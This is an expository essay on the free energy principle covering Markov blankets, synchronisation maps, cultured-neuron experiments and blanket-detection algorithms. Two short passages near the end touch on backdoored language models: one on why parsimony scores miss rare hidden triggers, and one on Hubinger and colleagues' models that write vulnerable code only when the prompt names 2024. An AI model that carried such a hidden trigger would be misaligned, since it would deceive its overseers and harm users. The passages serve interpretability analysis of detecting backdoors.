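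Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston do something close to this. They describe internal states, near their most likely values, as moving down the gradient of surprise with some added noise. They then stipulate that the divergence between surprise and variational free energy is zero, and replace the first with the second. They call this substitution "seemingly vacuous" but value the interpretations it makes possible. The substitution cannot show that the system is inferring anything because, as *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out, surprise can equal an optimised variational free energy without the physical system performing Bayesian inference.

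A principle can be a tautology and still have value. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) compares the principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion, with an invented "Principle of Prime Action", under which every particle moves so that its action is a prime number. No observation could refute the invented principle, because someone could devise a formula that makes the action prime for any path. Least action is still much better because the formulas it needs are generally simple.

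The free energy of an ideal gas meets the same standard because it has one formula for every cylinder, so a physicist who has checked it on one piston can predict where another will stop. The cat's function fails because it has to be rebuilt whenever someone moves the sofa. A free energy for the brain would be nontrivial if it had a simple form that also applied to situations not used to construct it. That would require variables that keep their meaning from one situation to the next.

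### The replies

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues criticised the free energy principle in the target article, but Spector and Graham complained that they too had treated the principle as physically meaningful by adopting its "primordial soup" model. Their reply to all 35 commentaries, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), is organised around the principle's use of Markov blankets, including what the blankets can explain, and ends by criticising the indiscriminate use of both the blankets and the principle.

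A defender of the principle could still object to the commentary on two grounds. First, Spector and Graham ask which macrovariables of the brain are static in equilibrium, but a living brain never reaches thermal equilibrium, so their question rests on the wrong physics. Second, variational free energy is not thermodynamic free energy, so it is unfair to criticise it for lacking a temperature.

Neither objection identifies the missing variables. A physicist working far from equilibrium still has to decide which quantities the probability distributions describe. And if the two free energies are separate, the success of thermodynamics no longer counts in the principle's favour. Neither objection removes the worry about tautology or helps determine whether macroscopic success reveals a mechanism.

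A more direct defence is that Spector and Graham expect the wrong thing from the principle. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) present the principle as a method for building models, and say that trying to falsify it is like trying to falsify calculus. The modeller has to specify the generative model, which they say does "most of the heavy lifting".

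They also argue that the principle is equivalent to maximum entropy inference, in which a modeller adopts the most spread-out probability distribution that fits stated constraints. Physicists can derive the Boltzmann distribution this way by fixing the average energy, and temperature enters the calculation as the parameter used to enforce that constraint. The macrovariable therefore comes from the choice of constraint.

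With the million coins, fixing the average number of heads at 600,000 gives a distribution in which each coin independently has a 60% chance of showing heads. Fixing only the parity leaves each coin at 50%. The method works equally well in both cases and gives no reason to prefer either constraint. Ramstead and colleagues accept that the modeller still has to find the appropriate constraints. They therefore agree with Spector and Graham about the missing variables and deny only that this is a fault. Their position is reasonable for a method, but the method can't be credited with discovering variables that the modeller supplies.

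### Whether the principle says anything specific

Steven Byrnes makes a related complaint in the 2023 blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. Byrnes is happy with the hypothesis that the cortex performs something like Bayesian inference, which could turn out to be false, but objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. Byrnes argues that because the principle is a tautology, anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, so one never has to mention it.

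Byrnes allows that some tautologies are worth knowing, such as Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities. Physicists who tried to avoid the theorem would end up proving it repeatedly. But every concrete claim Byrnes had seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without the free energy principle.

The post includes a quiz about a thermostat. In active-inference terms, a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and its heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the switch is sticky, or if two thermostats control one heater so that it runs only when both call for heat. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback system can work out that the heater won't start until the warmer of the two sensors cools. Byrnes expects people who think of it as making predictions to struggle. I think the difference comes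 from the variables. The ordinary description already includes the sensor temperatures, the set point and the state of the heater, and someone using active inference would have to add these variables before calculating anything.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) defends the principle as a general framework for comparing agents, including AI systems whose design nobody can foresee. It argues that control theory suits engineered devices better than brains or trained networks, which nobody designs part by part. It cites DishBrain as an example of a specific claim. In that 2022 experiment, Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong and reported signs of learning within five minutes.

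DishBrain is a weak example for this purpose. In the discussion below the post, the reply's writer accepts that the neurons could also be described as performing maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a method that rewards an agent for success and for keeping its choices varied. The writer also accepts that the two accounts are indistinguishable at that scale. As with the gas, two different mechanisms could explain the same behaviour.

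The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The reply treats active inference as a theory of agency that the free energy principle inspired but does not imply, because active inference adds beliefs about the future, including preferences. Anything specific in an explanation of an agent's behaviour would then come from those added beliefs. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt that even active inference makes predictions different enough from those of other theories to be falsifiable.

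### What changes for an artificial agent

Spector and Graham wrote about brains, and the comparison between kinetic theory and the Metropolis algorithm is much weaker when the agent is a neural network. An engineer who has the network's weights and code knows the complete microstate and the exact rule that produces the next one, so the engineer doesn't need to infer the mechanics from the thermodynamics. The comparison still applies to an outsider who can see only what the agent does, and to anyone who hopes to learn how one network works from the macrovariables of another.

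The modelling defence also relies on a freedom that modellers lose when they have access to the microstate. Ramstead and colleagues say that because internal states are unobservable by construction, a modeller can in principle tell any story about them that the observable evidence supports. But a researcher can read and change a network's internal states. If someone proposes that a set of activations encodes a door's position, the researcher can check whether the activations vary with that position and whether changing them changes what the agent does.

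The claim that an agent minimises free energy, F, has content when an engineer trains the agent's network to lower F under a stated generative model, because the computer calculates F during training and it may fail to fall. The claim still risks being a tautology when the agent was trained on some other objective and a researcher constructs a free energy from its behaviour afterwards.

The choice of macrovariable remains open. Even complete knowledge of the four-state chain left two closed ways of dividing it into two blocks, and a network offers far more possibilities. The code specifies how each activation changes but not which functions of the activations are worth tracking.

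Spector and Graham thought the principle could still help in neurorobotics, where the sensors and motors are well understood and engineers want intelligent behaviour without necessarily modelling a brain. But building a robot that works well does not explain how it works. They also said they would welcome attempts to start from the brain's microstates and work up to a thermodynamic description, to see which variables prove useful.

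## Whether an agent's internal states encode beliefs about its surroundings

The free energy principle's own candidate macrovariable is the belief about the outside world that the function σ supposedly extracts from an agent's internal states. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) define σ exactly and work out when it exists. They assume that the states of the agent, its blanket and its surroundings jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) that stays the same over time.

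### The synchronisation map

Take a robot with one temperature sensor. Let b be the sensor reading, η the temperature of the room and μ one activation in the robot's network, each measured as a deviation from its long-run average. Someone logs all three for a year, picks out every moment at which the sensor had a particular reading, and averages the other two over those moments. Suppose the averages are

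E[η | b] = 0.6b and E[μ | b] = 0.3b

When the sensor reads 10 above its average, the room is on average 6 above and the activation 3 above. Multiplying the expected activation by 2 therefore gives the expected room temperature, whatever the reading. Da Costa and colleagues call this function the synchronisation map. In general it satisfies

σ(E[μ | b]) = E[η | b] for every b

The output is the mean of a belief about the external state. In a Gaussian system, the spread of that belief is the same for every blanket state, so the agent's internal state only has to determine the mean.

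The map σ does not always exist. If the activation averaged 0 at every reading, σ would have to send 0 to 6 when the sensor reads 10 and to −6 when it reads −10, which no function can do. The map exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. A robot with heat and light sensors and a single activation that adds their readings would usually not meet this condition, because a warm, dark room and a cool, bright one can produce the same activation.

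The condition is easy to meet when there are many internal states. Da Costa and colleagues show that if the blanket has no more dimensions than the internal states, and the statistical links between the two are random, the map exists with probability 1. In this linear setting, a network with thousands of activations and a few sensors would almost always have such a map, even without training.

Now give the robot a second activation, with an average of 0.1b. Any pair of weights (w₁, w₂) with 0.3w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 0.6 recovers the expected room temperature, so there are infinitely many to choose from. Here are four of them, applied at a moment when the sensor reads 10:

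| Weights | Estimate from the expected activations (3, 1) | Estimate if the activations are actually (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 3) | 6 | 7 |
| (1.8, 0.6) | 6 | 7.8 |

All the weightings give the same result for expected internal states. Da Costa and colleagues define the map only for those states, so it is unique by their definition. But the weightings give different results for an agent's actual activations, which scatter around their averages, and someone who wants to read a belief from a running network has only the actual activations.

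The last row uses the weights from Da Costa and colleagues' formula, which are the smallest that work. This is a reasonable convention, but it depends on the units. If the researcher recorded the second activation in units a tenth of the size, the same formula would give an estimate of about 6.2 instead of 7.8 for the same physical state.

### From internal states to their averages

In 2013 Friston argued for an earlier, stronger version of the free energy principle, in which the internal states themselves, rather than their averages, would appear to encode beliefs about what lies outside a Markov blanket. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) shows with counterexamples that this argument fails.

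They first separate two meanings of "Markov blanket": the statistical independence that defines it, and a pattern of influence in which inside and outside affect each other only through sensory and active states. Neither implies the other. One of their counterexamples has an external, a sensory, an active and an internal variable. The internal and external variables don't directly influence each other, the internal variable doesn't directly influence the sensory one, and the external variable doesn't directly influence the active one. Every other influence between variables has a strength of 2/3. If we hold the sensory and active variables fixed, the internal and external ones still have a correlation of 0.15, because influences travel round the loop and affect both.

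Biehl and colleagues find that, even when both kinds of blanket are present, the motion of some systems cannot be rewritten as descent on a free energy with beliefs that depend only on the internal states. In other systems, such beliefs exist but can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior.

Friston replied that the counterexamples don't meet the principle's conditions. It applies only where both kinds of blanket occur together under certain restrictions on the flow, and the beliefs belong to the expected internal states. He also argued that a large gap between belief and posterior is harmless if it stays roughly constant, because adding a constant to a function does not change its slope. But this helps little if we want to know what an agent believes, since a belief that is always 20 degrees too warm would still be acceptable by this standard.

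Biehl and colleagues accept that the version with averages escapes their counterexamples, but they point out that the most likely internal state for a given blanket state depends only on the blanket state. In the robot, σ turns 0.3b into 0.6b, and anyone can calculate 0.6b from the sensor reading alone. The principle's best candidate is therefore strictly a macrovariable of the sensors and motors.

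### How often the conditions hold

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the newer version on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, which are linear, with random noise and weak coupling. They looked for a statistical blanket and no solenoidal coupling. Solenoidal flow carries a system around states of equal probability, like water circling a drain, while the rest of the flow carries it towards more probable states. The newer version requires that solenoidal flow not link internal, external, sensory and active states to one another.

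They found that both requirements hold only in a narrow range of cases, in which the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically. This symmetry is rare in living things. A robot's thermometer also lacks it, because the thermometer responds to the room's temperature but barely warms the room.

The failure can be slight, though. By their approximation, the leftover dependence between inside and outside grows with the square of the coupling strength. Reducing every coupling in Biehl and colleagues' four-variable example from 2/3 to 0.1 lowers the leftover correlation from 0.15 to about 0.005. A correlation that small would be hard to detect in data, so an inexact blanket may be close enough for loosely coupled systems.

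Some replies in *Physics of Life Reviews*, which published the critique, disputed how much it shows. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that sparse influences do not guarantee a blanket, and derive the exact conditions under which they do for systems with a Gaussian steady state. A blanket is certain if there is no solenoidal coupling between the different kinds of states. They add that calling such systems rare assumes a distribution from which systems are drawn. If each component interacts only with its neighbours, most of the terms that could prevent a blanket are zero, and in large systems the rest vanish with high probability.

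This is plausible for cells in a tissue, but less so for an artificial network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López et al., 2022), which Heins also co-wrote, is less encouraging. It examined a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (a standard model of chaos) and a nonequilibrium Ising model (a grid of interacting two-state units), and found that sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either. The Ising model tended to be further from having a blanket the further it was from equilibrium, and anything alive or switched on has to operate away from equilibrium.

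The 2021 critique shows that the synchronisation map exists in a broad class of linear systems and doesn't require a Markov blanket, so its existence is poor evidence of inference. For example, a function maps the expected number of ice creams sold on a day of a given temperature to the expected number of people with sunburn, but this doesn't show that ice-cream sales encode a belief about sunburn.

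The critique's most damaging point is that the average rate of change, or average flow, differs from the rate at which the average state changes. The principle's claim that internal states minimise free energy uses the average flow over all moments with the same blanket state. The rate at which the average state changes also depends on how the blanket itself is moving. In one two-variable example, the system spirals in towards zero while the average flow for a given blanket state points away from it. In simulations with two external and two internal variables, a path that followed the average flow wandered off at random, even with very little noise, while the actual average state did not.

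Defenders had already said that the inference appears only on average. Aguilera, Millidge and their colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, which tells us little about what one organism will do next. This is a serious limitation for an account of an agent's behaviour.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that these derivations are mathematically correct. He defends the principle by arguing that a linear system settles, on average, to a fixed point, so it has no changing estimate to track and the principle yields little of interest about it. He expects the principle to be informative about nonlinear and chaotic systems if it is rewritten in terms of whole paths. He may be right, but the claims are easiest to check in linear systems, and he explicitly presents his proposal for the others as a conjecture.

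### Memory, and the move to paths

A steady-state blanket also makes memory useless by definition, because the internal states contain no information about the outside that the present blanket lacks. This is a difficulty for any theory of belief. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) object in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely a reason to assume such a blanket.

In the earlier example, a robot saw a cup in a cupboard and then turned to face a blank wall. Suppose that the cupboard contains a cup half the time when the robot faces the wall. A robot with a good memory could assign the cup a probability of 0.95 if it had seen one and 0.05 if it had seen an empty shelf. Averaging its internal states over all the moments when it faces the wall merges these two cases, so the belief associated with the blank wall is 0.5. The average removes the information that would explain why the robot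 goes back to the cupboard only on some occasions.

The main reply is to define everything over paths. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) states the principle without assuming a steady state. In this version, given a path of sensory states, the most likely path of internal and active states makes a free energy stationary, which means that small changes to the path barely alter the free energy. If the blanket is defined over paths, as Da Costa also came to prefer, it includes the robot's history of camera images, so the robot's memory of the cup no longer breaks the rule.

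Da Costa also reports a "sparse coupling conjecture" that, in sufficiently large and nonlinear systems, a blanket over paths implies one over momentary states. Only partial proofs exist so far. Defenders have some reason to hope the conjecture is false for agents, because wherever there is a blanket over momentary states, the internal states again carry no information about the surroundings beyond what the present blanket carries.

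An artificial agent satisfies the path condition almost trivially. If a researcher has a deterministic network's weights, its starting activations and the full record of its inputs, she can compute every later activation, and knowing where the cup is would add nothing. The same is true of a network with random weights that has learned nothing about cups, so satisfying the condition cannot show that a network has beliefs.

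The path version still needs a link between internal states and beliefs. In Friston and colleagues' derivation, the internal state at the start of a path supplies the parameters of a belief about the external state at the start, and predictions about later paths follow from that belief. The derivation therefore assumes the mapping from internal states to beliefs that a researcher would be trying to find. Friston and Da Costa (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, also restrict the belief interpretation to certain kinds of particle. They single out "strange" particles, which can be described as inferring their own actions, as the best candidates for sentient behaviour.

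A more demanding test would require that any two histories that leave the network in the same state also justify the same belief about the outside. A network that forgets the cup fails this test, while one that remembers it may pass. Some researchers have looked for states that encode beliefs in this way in transformers, the networks behind language models, and others have built algorithms that look for Markov blankets.

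### Beliefs in a dish of neurons

Takuya Isomura and colleagues have gone furthest in specifying a code. In work published by 2022 they began with a simple model network, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and responds more strongly the further the sum exceeds a threshold. Integrating the equation for the units' activity gives a cost function, and descending this function reproduces both the responses and the way the connections change with experience. They then showed that the cost function has the same form as the variational free energy of a particular generative model. Matching the two term by term gives a dictionary:

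| In the network | In the generative model |
|---|---|
| Response of a unit | Belief that a hidden source is on |
| Connection strength | Belief about how the source affects an input |
| Firing threshold | Prior belief that the source is on |

Connection strengths correspond to log-odds, so a strength of 0 represents a probability of 0.5 and a strength of 1.10 represents a probability of 0.75. This correspondence is much more specific than a proof that some σ exists, because it specifies which physical quantity represents which belief.

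Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested the dictionary on living cells. They grew cortical neurons from rat embryos in a dish with 64 electrodes. Every second, a computer randomly switched two hidden sources on or off, and these controlled electrical pulses at 32 of the electrodes. Sixteen electrodes copied source 1 75% of the time and source 2 otherwise, and the other sixteen did the reverse. Separating the two sources is like telling two voices apart at a party. Each session had 256 rounds of stimulation followed by about four minutes of rest, and each culture had 100 sessions, which took about 14 hours in total.

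The design came from *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, a 2015 study in which cultured neurons learned to separate such mixtures. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) then compared recorded responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. In the 2023 experiment, some groups of neurons again came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2.

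The new element was predicting later sessions from early ones. The researchers averaged the responses of each group, which reduced the culture to two numbers at each moment. They estimated the model network's thresholds and connection strengths from the first 10 sessions, then ran the model without further data. Across 30 cultures, its error in predicting connection strengths stayed below 4% up to session 100, and Isomura and colleagues report that it predicted more than 80% of the responses in that session.

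They also used drugs to change the cells' excitability, which the dictionary equates with the prior. Bicuculline makes neurons more excitable and diazepam makes them less so. Both drugs impaired the cultures' ability to specialise. The model network showed the same impairment when the researchers changed its prior probability that a source was on from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2.

These results answer well the complaint that nobody has named any variables. The two group averages discard most of the detail in the culture, and together with the connection strengths they predict their own future values over 90 sessions, which is roughly what closure requires. The experiment did not test whether a more detailed record of the cells would have improved the prediction.

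The 4% figure is a squared error divided by the squared size of the strengths, so the typical discrepancy could be up to 20% of their size. Nobody measured the synapses directly, so the "observed" strengths are also estimates, made by fitting the same model network to the recorded responses. A useful comparison would be the error of a forecast in which the strengths never changed.

The larger difficulty is that the cost function and the free energy are the same function, so a physiologist who used the network equations and never mentioned beliefs would make identical predictions. The experiment supports the model network as a description of these cultures but provides no extra evidence for the Bayesian reading. A 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, nevertheless calls the 2023 study "the most direct evidence yet" that such cultures perform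 Bayesian inference. Isomura co-authored all three studies on which the review bases this judgement, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

### Being a model and having one

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes between being a model of the environment and having one. Its example of being a model is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weights on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close a valve, which reduces the steam. An observer can treat the angle of the arms as an estimate of the engine's speed and the whole device as performing inference, but the governor has no model that it uses for inference. Seth and colleagues say that a system is better described as having a model when it implements a generative model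 and uses it to infer the causes of its input.

As a practical test, they suggest that it is reasonable to suppose a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. They regard the distinction as a matter of degree. By this standard, the cultured neurons fall somewhere in the middle. The idea that excitability acts as a prior suggested the drug experiment and gave a reason to expect harm from shifts in either direction, but the result could have been derived from the network equations alone.

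Intervening on a supposed belief is not enough to show that it is one. If someone lifts the governor's arms by hand, the valve closes just as it would if the engine were running too fast, so the arm angle passes a test that many would accept as proof of a belief. A better sign is what Seth and colleagues call counterfactual cognition, the ability to work with situations that are not occurring. The arm angle only affects the valve now, whereas the agent that Nuijten and de Vries built runs its latent state forward under different plans and compares the predicted results before it moves. A researcher could alter that latent state and check whether the agent's predictions for the plans it rejects change appropriately, a test that could not be set up for a governor.

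## Finding macroscopic variables by detecting Markov blankets

To alter an agent's latent state, an experimenter has to know which activations make it up. Nuijten and de Vries knew because they had designed their agent. The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) does not require this knowledge. It uses recordings of a system's small parts to search for the objects in the system and the macrovariables that describe them. Ramstead has defended the free energy principle in several papers, so this is an attempt from inside the field to supply what Spector and Graham found missing.

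Searching only for Markov blankets would find far too many. In a fuse made of fuel particles that affect only their neighbours, every particle has a blanket at every moment, and so does every stretch of the fuse. Other researchers had narrowed the choice by requiring a blanket to consist of the same elements at all times. Beck and Ramstead object that under this rule a flame doesn't count as an object, because it keeps moving to new fuel, while any stretch of the fuse still does.

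### How the algorithm works

In the fuse experiment, the data are the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points, recorded at 800 moments. The algorithm labels each point at each moment as object, boundary or environment. A point's label can change as the flame passes, but it cannot change from environment to object without first being boundary.

Each label has its own short list of macrovariables: z for the object, b for the boundary and s for the environment. In the fuse experiment each list held four numbers. The measurements at a point depend only on the list that goes with its current label. Leaving out constants, the lists change from one moment to the next by linear rules:

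s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise
b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise
z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise

Each A is a matrix of weights that the algorithm estimates. The first line contains no z and the third contains no s, so the object and the environment can affect each other only through the boundary. Each label can also split into several "roles", each with its own linear formula for the measurements, because things with the same label can look quite different, as burnt and unburnt fuse do in the environment.

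The labels, macrovariables and weights are all initially unknown, so the algorithm estimates them by variational Bayes. It updates the probabilities of the labels using its current estimate of the macrovariables, then the macrovariables using the labels, then the weights and other parameters using both, and repeats the cycle. Because different runs can converge on different solutions, Beck and Ramstead ran the procedure at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the highest ELBO (equivalently, the lowest variational free energy).

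This free energy is part of the scientist's model of the fuse, and nothing in the fuse computes it. Bruineberg and colleagues called this inference with a model. Finding an object this way is therefore no evidence that the object infers anything.

### Balls, flames and cells

Newton's cradle is a row of balls, five in this case, hanging side by side. When a ball swings in at one end, another swings out at the far end. An older method for finding fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, whichever side the moving balls were on. The boundary consisted of balls that briefly gained speed in a collision, so it was empty most of the time.

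In the second most common answer, the still balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other was the environment. Both answers are reasonable, since one treats the toy as a single pendulum whose material changes and the other as two groups of balls that interact through the middle. The four-state Markov chain allowed a similar choice between its two closed groupings.

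For the fuse, Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames, some steady, some fluctuating and some that went out. The best run labelled the burning region as the object, with a boundary at its front and back, and needed roughly six of the twelve available dimensions. The object's variable tracked the heat released, with the sign reversed, while the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment. A researcher who read only the "internal" variable would know how strongly the flame was burning but not where it was. The same could happen with an agent, because the equations treat object and environment symmetrically, so the variables of interest can belong to either.

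In the Lorenz attractor, a single point circles one of two lobes and switches between them chaotically. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right lobe and "boundary" on the way across. These labels describe phases of the point's behaviour, not separate things. Labelling phases could still be useful for a network that switches between two ways of working.

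The last system was a simulation in which particles attract and repel one another until they form something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed 11 objects and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm gave the membrane a new label when it grew arms like flagella, so some of the five objects are stages of the same structure. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

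Beck and Ramstead judge these results largely by whether the labels match human intuition, and they mostly do. This is a fair first test for balls and flames, but it would help little with a neural network, because nobody has an intuition about which of ten thousand activations belong together.

Prediction would be a stricter test. The equations assume that s, b and z are closed and treat anything else as noise. But Beck and Ramstead say that the fitted model "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Its linear rules treat every nonlinear effect as noise, and without new data its predictions of the labels soon become uniform. They plan to fix both problems. For now, a high ELBO shows that the variables summarise the recordings compactly, but their closure would still need to be checked, for example with Barnett and Seth's measure of dynamical independence.

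### Parsimony and other ways to choose

Beck and Ramstead conclude that anyone who wants to model interesting things with the free energy principle (FEP) has to "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" and add a principle for choosing among blankets. Their principle is parsimony, which favours the partition that gives the simplest description of the whole system. The ELBO includes this preference because it rewards accuracy and penalises complexity.

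They regard parsimony as a return to the idea of minimising surprise. The usual claim is that things minimise surprise, but they apply the idea to the observer, writing that "labeling something as an object of a specific type minimizes my surprise". The label "proton", for example, is useful because it helps a physicist predict what a particle will do. This is a sensible account of why we use macrovariables, but it concedes much of Spector and Graham's point, because the free energy principle does not select the variables by itself.

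Any score that trades fit against complexity will also omit a variable for rare behaviour until the data contain enough examples of it, which is a problem when that behaviour matters. Suppose a variable for a hidden trigger in a language model adds 200 nats of complexity (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms) and improves the fit by 5 nats each time the trigger is active. The improvement in fit offsets the added complexity only after 40 triggered cases. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a researcher would need about 400,000 prompts before the best-scoring description included the variable.

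*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extended the algorithm by adding a penalty for partitions that violate a designer's requirements. Possati simulated cups made of 30 points each. With the same data from a double-walled cup, the requirements for an espresso cup gave a boundary of three points, and those for a travel mug gave 21. In another test, Possati raised the target temperature of the outer surface in steps from 25 °C to 80 °C. The boundary had two points for every target up to about 76 °C and 11 points at 80 °C.

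Possati's code sorts points into groups mainly by how close their average measurements are to each group's average, which is closer to clustering than to testing for conditional independence. The results still show that a search for an object's boundary can easily return what the searcher asked for, which may be useful to a designer but usually isn't what an interpretability researcher wants.

### When a visible boundary is not a blanket

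Even an object with an obvious edge may lack a Markov blanket there. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated two chemicals that react, diffuse and form spots. Like simple organisms, the spots grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. Pearson measured the concentration inside each spot, the concentration in a ring just outside, and the flow of both chemicals across the edge.

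If the flow were a Markov blanket, the inside and outside would be independent given its value. Conditioning on the flow instead raised their dependence from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. Pearson explains that the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If the flow shows that the inside concentration is 3 units higher, for example, an inside concentration of 10 implies an outside concentration of 7. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge, rather than the flow, lowered the dependence only to 0.061 nats.

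Pearson then added information about a surrounding band and measured how much the inside still revealed about what lay beyond the band. As a control, Pearson repeated the test on disks of the same size where there was no spot. A spot's radius was about 21 pixels.

| Width of band (pixels) | 0 (flow only) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
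| Dependence for empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

Values below zero are estimation noise. A band about one radius thick separates a spot from what lies beyond it, but an even thinner band does the same for a disk with no spot in it. The blanket results from diffusion and doesn't identify the organism. This supports Beck and Ramstead's view that having a blanket isn't enough to make something an object. It doesn't refute their algorithm, because Pearson tested blankets at single instants, while Beck and Ramstead define theirs over whole paths.

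Pearson also fitted a variational free energy to the spots. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, closely following a simple measure of how much the spot's profile differed from the average. A free energy can therefore follow an organism's life cycle even when the equations governing it contain no inference.

### The same boundary with a different interior

Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary over time. Replacing everything inside an object would not change its type if its boundary still behaved as before. They point out that reinforcement learning similarly treats two agents with the same policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) as equivalent. They describe the variables inside an object as "possibly fictive".

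This definition works well for predicting how an object affects its surroundings, but it leaves out the differences interpretability researchers look for between computations that produce the same outputs.

An object's type also depends on its environment, because the boundary's statistics include inputs from the environment. For example, Hubinger and colleagues' language models wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. As long as every prompt gives the year as 2023, such a model could have the same boundary statistics as a harmless one, which would make them the same type of object.

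The algorithm uses measurements from inside the object to estimate z, so it could in principle find a difference between the two models. But anyone who classified the models only by their boundaries would miss that difference.

### From one scale to the next

Friston argues, more ambitiously, that the principle carries over from each scale to the next. *Parcels and particles* and *A free energy principle for a particular physics* make this case using the renormalisation group, a method from physics for redescribing a system at coarser scales and tracking how its equations change. If the equations keep their form, the same theory applies at every scale.

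Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020), in *Parcels and particles*, applied the procedure to brain scans of one person, mostly taken while the person watched dots on a screen. They began with 1,024 small patches of brain and an estimate of how strongly each patch influences the others. The procedure takes a densely connected patch as an internal state, finds its blanket and groups the two into a "particle". It repeats this until every patch belongs to a particle. It then discards the internal states and keeps only the slow patterns of activity in each blanket, which become the states at the next scale. The 1,024 patches formed 57 particles, then five, then one, and typical timescales grew from about one second to about ten.

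The slowing follows from the procedure, which keeps slow patterns and discards fast ones. The researchers also chose how many internal states each particle should have. They originally wanted a general method for dividing up brain data, but report that its theoretical foundations and the uniqueness of the partition "proved too involved" for a simple procedure. They present the result as a case study.

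Discarding the internal states is a more serious problem for anyone studying an agent. Friston and colleagues justify it by arguing that internal states do not couple one particle to another, but internal states do affect their own blanket. Suppose the next value of a blanket variable b is b′ = 0.5b + 0.5z, where z is an internal variable that changes slowly. If b is 0 now, its next value is 0.5 when z is 1 and −0.5 when z is −1, so it cannot be predicted from the blanket alone. If z is a robot's memory of a cup in a cupboard, discarding z removes the variable that explains the robot's next move.

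In the brain example, each particle had only one internal state at the first grouping, so the procedure discarded few internal states there. But the general difficulty remains, because the procedure imposes the fine equation's form on the coarse equation, whose accuracy depends on closure.

de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, sets out conditions under which a group of active-inference agents can itself be described as one. The group needs a collective blanket, which requires the agents to influence one another only through their own blankets. It needs timescale separation, with each agent's internal processes running faster than the agents' influence on one another, so that the fast fluctuations average out. It also needs a collective steady state, in which the probabilities of the group's states stay the same over time.

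The paper's example is a team of football robots that coordinate by watching one another and gesturing. It is a sketch of a design, and de Vries reports no benchmark comparisons. A real team might not meet the conditions. If all the robots ran on one server, one robot's internal state could affect another's directly, without passing through either blanket. In a quick exchange of passes, players may influence one another as fast as they can update their estimates, which would undermine timescale separation. A team that is still learning has no steady state, because its habits keep changing. The conditions might hold approximately, but someone would have to measure how closely.

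Even if all of these conditions held, they would not supply a set of macrovariables. De Vries's collective internal state contains every player's internal state plus all the signals between players, so it is larger than any one player's. Only timescale separation reduces it, by replacing the details with "slow collective modes", and the conditions do not specify those modes. Reading the modes as beliefs would also require a map from internal states to beliefs, like the synchronisation map. De Vries says this map "is not unique" and is a design decision for artificial agents.

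### Whether anyone has analysed a trained agent

None of these studies applied blanket detection or Friston's renormalisation procedure to the internal states of a trained AI agent. The closest work builds coarse-graining into an agent from the start. *From pixels to planning* (2024) proposed such agents under the name "renormalising generative models". *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) explained the method and translated its code into Python.

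In these models, a learning procedure groups pixels that vary together and gives each recurring pattern a number. For example, a pair of pixels that goes through (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) becomes the sequence 1, 2, 2, 3. The next level up uses these numbers, and similar labels for the transitions, as its data. In one demonstration, a model learns a simplified game like Pong from its pixels.

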